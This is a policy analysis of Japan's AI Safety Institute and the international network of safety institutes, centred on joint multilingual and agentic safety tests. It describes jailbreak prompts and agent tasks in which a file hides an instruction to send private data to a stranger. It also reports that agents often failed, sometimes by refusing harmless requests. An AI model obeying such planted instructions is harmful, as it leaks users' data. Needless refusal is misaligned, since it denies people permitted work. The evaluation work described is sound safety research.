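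Matsuo judged policy mainly by its economic effect. According to JEF, he said that countries used AI policy partly for political appeal, and that Japan had to think about what would really work for the economy. He also suggested that a change of administration in the United States might give Japanese companies another chance to grow globally. He didn't mention joint testing or other countries' safety institutes. Toyoda asked Murakami about international cooperation and Matsuo about startups.

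Matsuo was more modest about Japan's competitive strength. At the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 22 May 2024, Murai recalled him saying that Japan had been losing by 20 to 80 and was now losing by 30 to 70. Murai also praised Matsuo's paper for its ideas on Japan's position within Asia.

According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, an unnamed member said at the same meeting that Japan had a strong presence in international discussions, but that few people did the actual work, so a lot depended on particular individuals. The member added that Japan was doing as much as Singapore in some areas but people abroad didn't see it, and hoped that the government, companies or the institute would do more to explain Japan's work to the world. Murakami was already doing some of this, and was in Seoul that day for an AI summit where world leaders had just agreed to build the network.

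### The international network

Leaders of ten countries and the EU backed the idea on 21 May in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted their institutes to share information about AI models, track harms and incidents, and develop tests together. The statement left each country free to decide how much to share.

According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, Germany and Italy signed the statement but didn't become members, and Kenya filled the last place. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their institutes launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

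The United States did not remain chair. Slides by Korea AISI mention the change of administration in Washington and describe the leadership as undecided from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 until July. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

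The network has recently focused mostly on how to test AI well. In early 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their tests repeatable and consider different languages and cultures, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Later that year they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best.

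The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes published papers on related questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper was about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone. Japan's institute could have written it, since its own guides deal with whole systems, but it isn't listed as an author. The network plans to look more closely at AI agents next.

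### Testing models in ten languages

Japan was one of four countries, with the United States, Britain and Singapore, that led the network's first joint test in November 2024, on one of Meta's Llama 3 models. The next test asked whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how it worked:

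1. The organisers chose 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.
2. The institutes translated them into nine languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Kiswahili, although some translations were incomplete.
3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
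4. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest and protection of intellectual property strongest. In Japanese, French, Korean and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct refusal, which would seem impolite, so a tester who counts only flat refusals could misjudge the models.

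Japan's institute contributed substantially by running the Japanese prompts independently, with a slightly different technical set-up, to see whether that affected the results. Only Australia did the same, for Mandarin. The prompts included 48 from a dataset by the National Institute of Informatics. The work also suited Japan. Murakami had argued at the roundtable that Japanese engineers have an advantage in language technology because they have to think about both English and Japanese from the start.

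The results are only a rough guide to the safety of AI in general. The institutes tested two models, mostly once in each language, and few people checked the answers. Some translations were too literal, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere might not know. Vij and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the method, and the test was more useful for that than for measuring the models.

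### Testing AI agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's next test, which was of agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. In one kind of task, a user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A safe agent ignores the instruction and does what the user asked.

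The better model's agent passed only about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the other model's passed about 23%. A failure was not necessarily harmful, since an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. The pass rates were well below those in the multilingual test, which suggests that it is harder to make a model safe when it can act, although the two tests used different models and tasks.

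The AI judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human evaluators in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. They were usually too lenient. This finding is useful to Japan's institute because its own guide allows companies to have a language model grade answers.

Japan had a smaller part this time. It scored the Japanese results and, with Australia and South Korea, checked Singapore's scores in English. France and South Korea ran extra experiments, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.

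The Australian government nevertheless names Japan, Singapore and Britain as the leaders of both tests in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Japan may have helped to plan and coordinate them, as it had with the first test. But Singapore ran the multilingual test and most of the work on fraud and leaks, so "leader" overstates Japan's role in the testing itself.

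The unnamed council member's worry about staffing still seems justified. Of the roughly 70 contributors to the agent test, only three, including Murakami, were from the Japanese side. When Murakami and colleagues presented the joint tests at a Japanese conference in May 2025, the seven authors included people from a security company, the National Institute of Informatics and the University of Tokyo, where Matsuo works. There is no sign that he took part.

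The institute has also made Japan more visible in other ways. In January 2026 it held an international forum on trustworthy AI with the Cabinet Office. In May, according to J-AISI's *活動(International)*, it signed a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It had reached an agreement with Anthropic seven months earlier.

### Asia and the Global South

In his closing remarks to the AI Strategy Council in June 2025, Matsuo also said that Japan should build on the Hiroshima AI Process and help Asia and the Global South (developing countries in general) to train people and develop AI. This takes up one sentence in the Cabinet Office's minutes, after his points about Japan's own growth. He didn't say which organisation should do the work.

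Kiuchi (2025), in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*, put the government's cooperation with developing countries under the Global Partnership on AI rather than mainly under the institute.

The institute organised a joint training programme with Japan's aid agency, JICA, and a cybersecurity centre run with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It has also exchanged views with Malaysia and Kenya, and it plans technical cooperation to help emerging countries build their own capacity. It doesn't say how many people it has trained. This work fits the first half of Matsuo's request, training people, better than the second. Teaching officials to assess AI is useful, but it doesn't give a country the computers, data or engineers to build it.

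Kenya's experience in the multilingual test shows how such cooperation can go wrong. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes the test as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but didn't choose the models, decide what to measure or repeat the test. The criticism is fair, though a little harsh. Kenya gained experience, and without the test there would be less evidence about safety in Kiswahili. It also had more influence over the agent test, for which it wrote some of the tasks. If the institute expands its training, it should teach its partners to design and run their own tests as well as to translate and score other people's.

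### How the comparison has aged

Matsuo's comparison was a reasonable summary in April 2024, but every part of it has since become more complicated.

Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The American name closely matches Matsuo's description. The United States is still a member of the network, and its standards agency, NIST, published the members' points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But the United States isn't listed as a participant in either the multilingual or the agent test.

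Britain's institute, already much larger than Japan's, now has "security" in its name, while Japan's has kept "safety". This makes it harder to group the two countries together. Matsuo was comparing their policies rather than their institutes, though, and they could still have similar views on regulation. Japan has gained a presence in the network, as Matsuo hoped, but Britain, which took over as coordinator when the American chairmanship lapsed, has more influence.

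At the June 2025 council meeting, an unnamed member said that Europe was showing signs of a reaction against excessive regulation. The member also described confusion in the United States, caused by the change of government and by differences between federal and state policy. By contrast, the member thought Japan had been consistent in combining innovation with a response to risk. When Matsuo summed up the discussion, he repeated the praise for Japan's approach but left out the remarks about Europe and the United States.

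Japan may now be moving towards stricter rules itself. On 11 November 2026 a government working group discussed a draft that would require companies to take safety measures for AI above a certain level of capability. The draft would also let the government demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). If the draft becomes law, Japan could still claim to strike a balance, but it would be closer to the EU than it was when Matsuo made the comparison.

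Japan is more cautious about international commitments. That same month, Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France but didn't sign the final document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026). There is no public evidence of what Matsuo thinks about her decision or the draft rules.

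He also has not publicly revised his comparison. He came closest in April 2026, when he grouped countries by their power and level of development (the United States, middle powers and developing countries) rather than by how strictly they regulate AI. This could mean he no longer finds the old comparison useful, but he was answering a different question, about Japan's overall strategy.
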